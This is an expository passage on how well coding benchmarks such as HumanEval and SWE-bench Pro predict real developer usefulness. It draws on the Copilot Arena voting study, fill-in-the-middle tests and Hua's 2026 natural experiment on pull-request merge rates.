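Short set tasks cannot show what happens in people's own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a free add-on for the code editor VS Code. The add-on shows a developer suggestions from two models, and the developer accepts one or keeps typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

Chi and colleagues' ranking bore almost no relation to the rankings on LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, with correlations between −0.15 and 0.10. It agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, with correlations of 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 overall. Chi and colleagues did not include HumanEval in this comparison, but they point out that their users' work differs from its problems. Only 18% of that work involved algorithm problems. The median input was 1,600 characters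 long, against about 400 for HumanEval, and one in twenty exceeded 18,000.

The low correlations are weaker evidence against HumanEval than they seem, because the ten models were close in strength and the votes were noisy. Users accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time, even though the add-on put the models' suggestions in random order. The ratings imply that the highest-rated model would beat the lowest-rated one in only about 55% of votes. With at most ten models, even the correlation of 0.62 could be due to chance.

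People who accept more of a model's suggestions also don't necessarily work faster. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, people accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34B's autocomplete suggestions and 15% of GPT-3.5's, yet the two models saved them similar amounts of time.

HumanEval doesn't test whether a model can insert code between existing lines, which developers often need. Chi and colleagues tested this skill by removing a random stretch of the solution from HumanEval problems. With a standard prompt, GPT-4o mini filled the gap correctly 9.9% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56.1%. Most failures were formatting faults or repeated code, not bad logic. When the prompt let the models repeat some of the surrounding code, which a program then trimmed off, the scores rose to 42.9% and 73.0%. A high score on the original HumanEval therefore does not guarantee that a model can work inside existing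 code, even on the same problems.

### Newer models and finished work

By 2026 the leading models' HumanEval scores were too close to predict which model was more useful. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined whether SWE-bench Pro scores predict usefulness. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua compared the same developers' work with and without Fable 5. The control group was 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5.

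Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that were merged within seven days. For the 297 Fable 5 users, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to the model (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also examined upgrades from one Claude model to the next, in which the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to 10.2%).

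Like HumanEval in 2026, the merge rate was already near its ceiling, so it had little room to show improvement. Before the upgrades, developers who switched were merging 94.5% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample from the Fable 5 comparison, 95% of the pull requests had been merged by their own authors, usually without anyone else's approval. The weekly count has no ceiling, but its interval doesn't rule out a gain of 10%, which would matter to most software teams.

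Hua suspects that developers mostly give the model work that the older model could already do. The descriptions and types of their pull requests did not change after the upgrades, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, a stronger model will raise output only once people give it harder tasks. Merge counts also don't reflect any time a better model saves on changes developers would have merged anyway.
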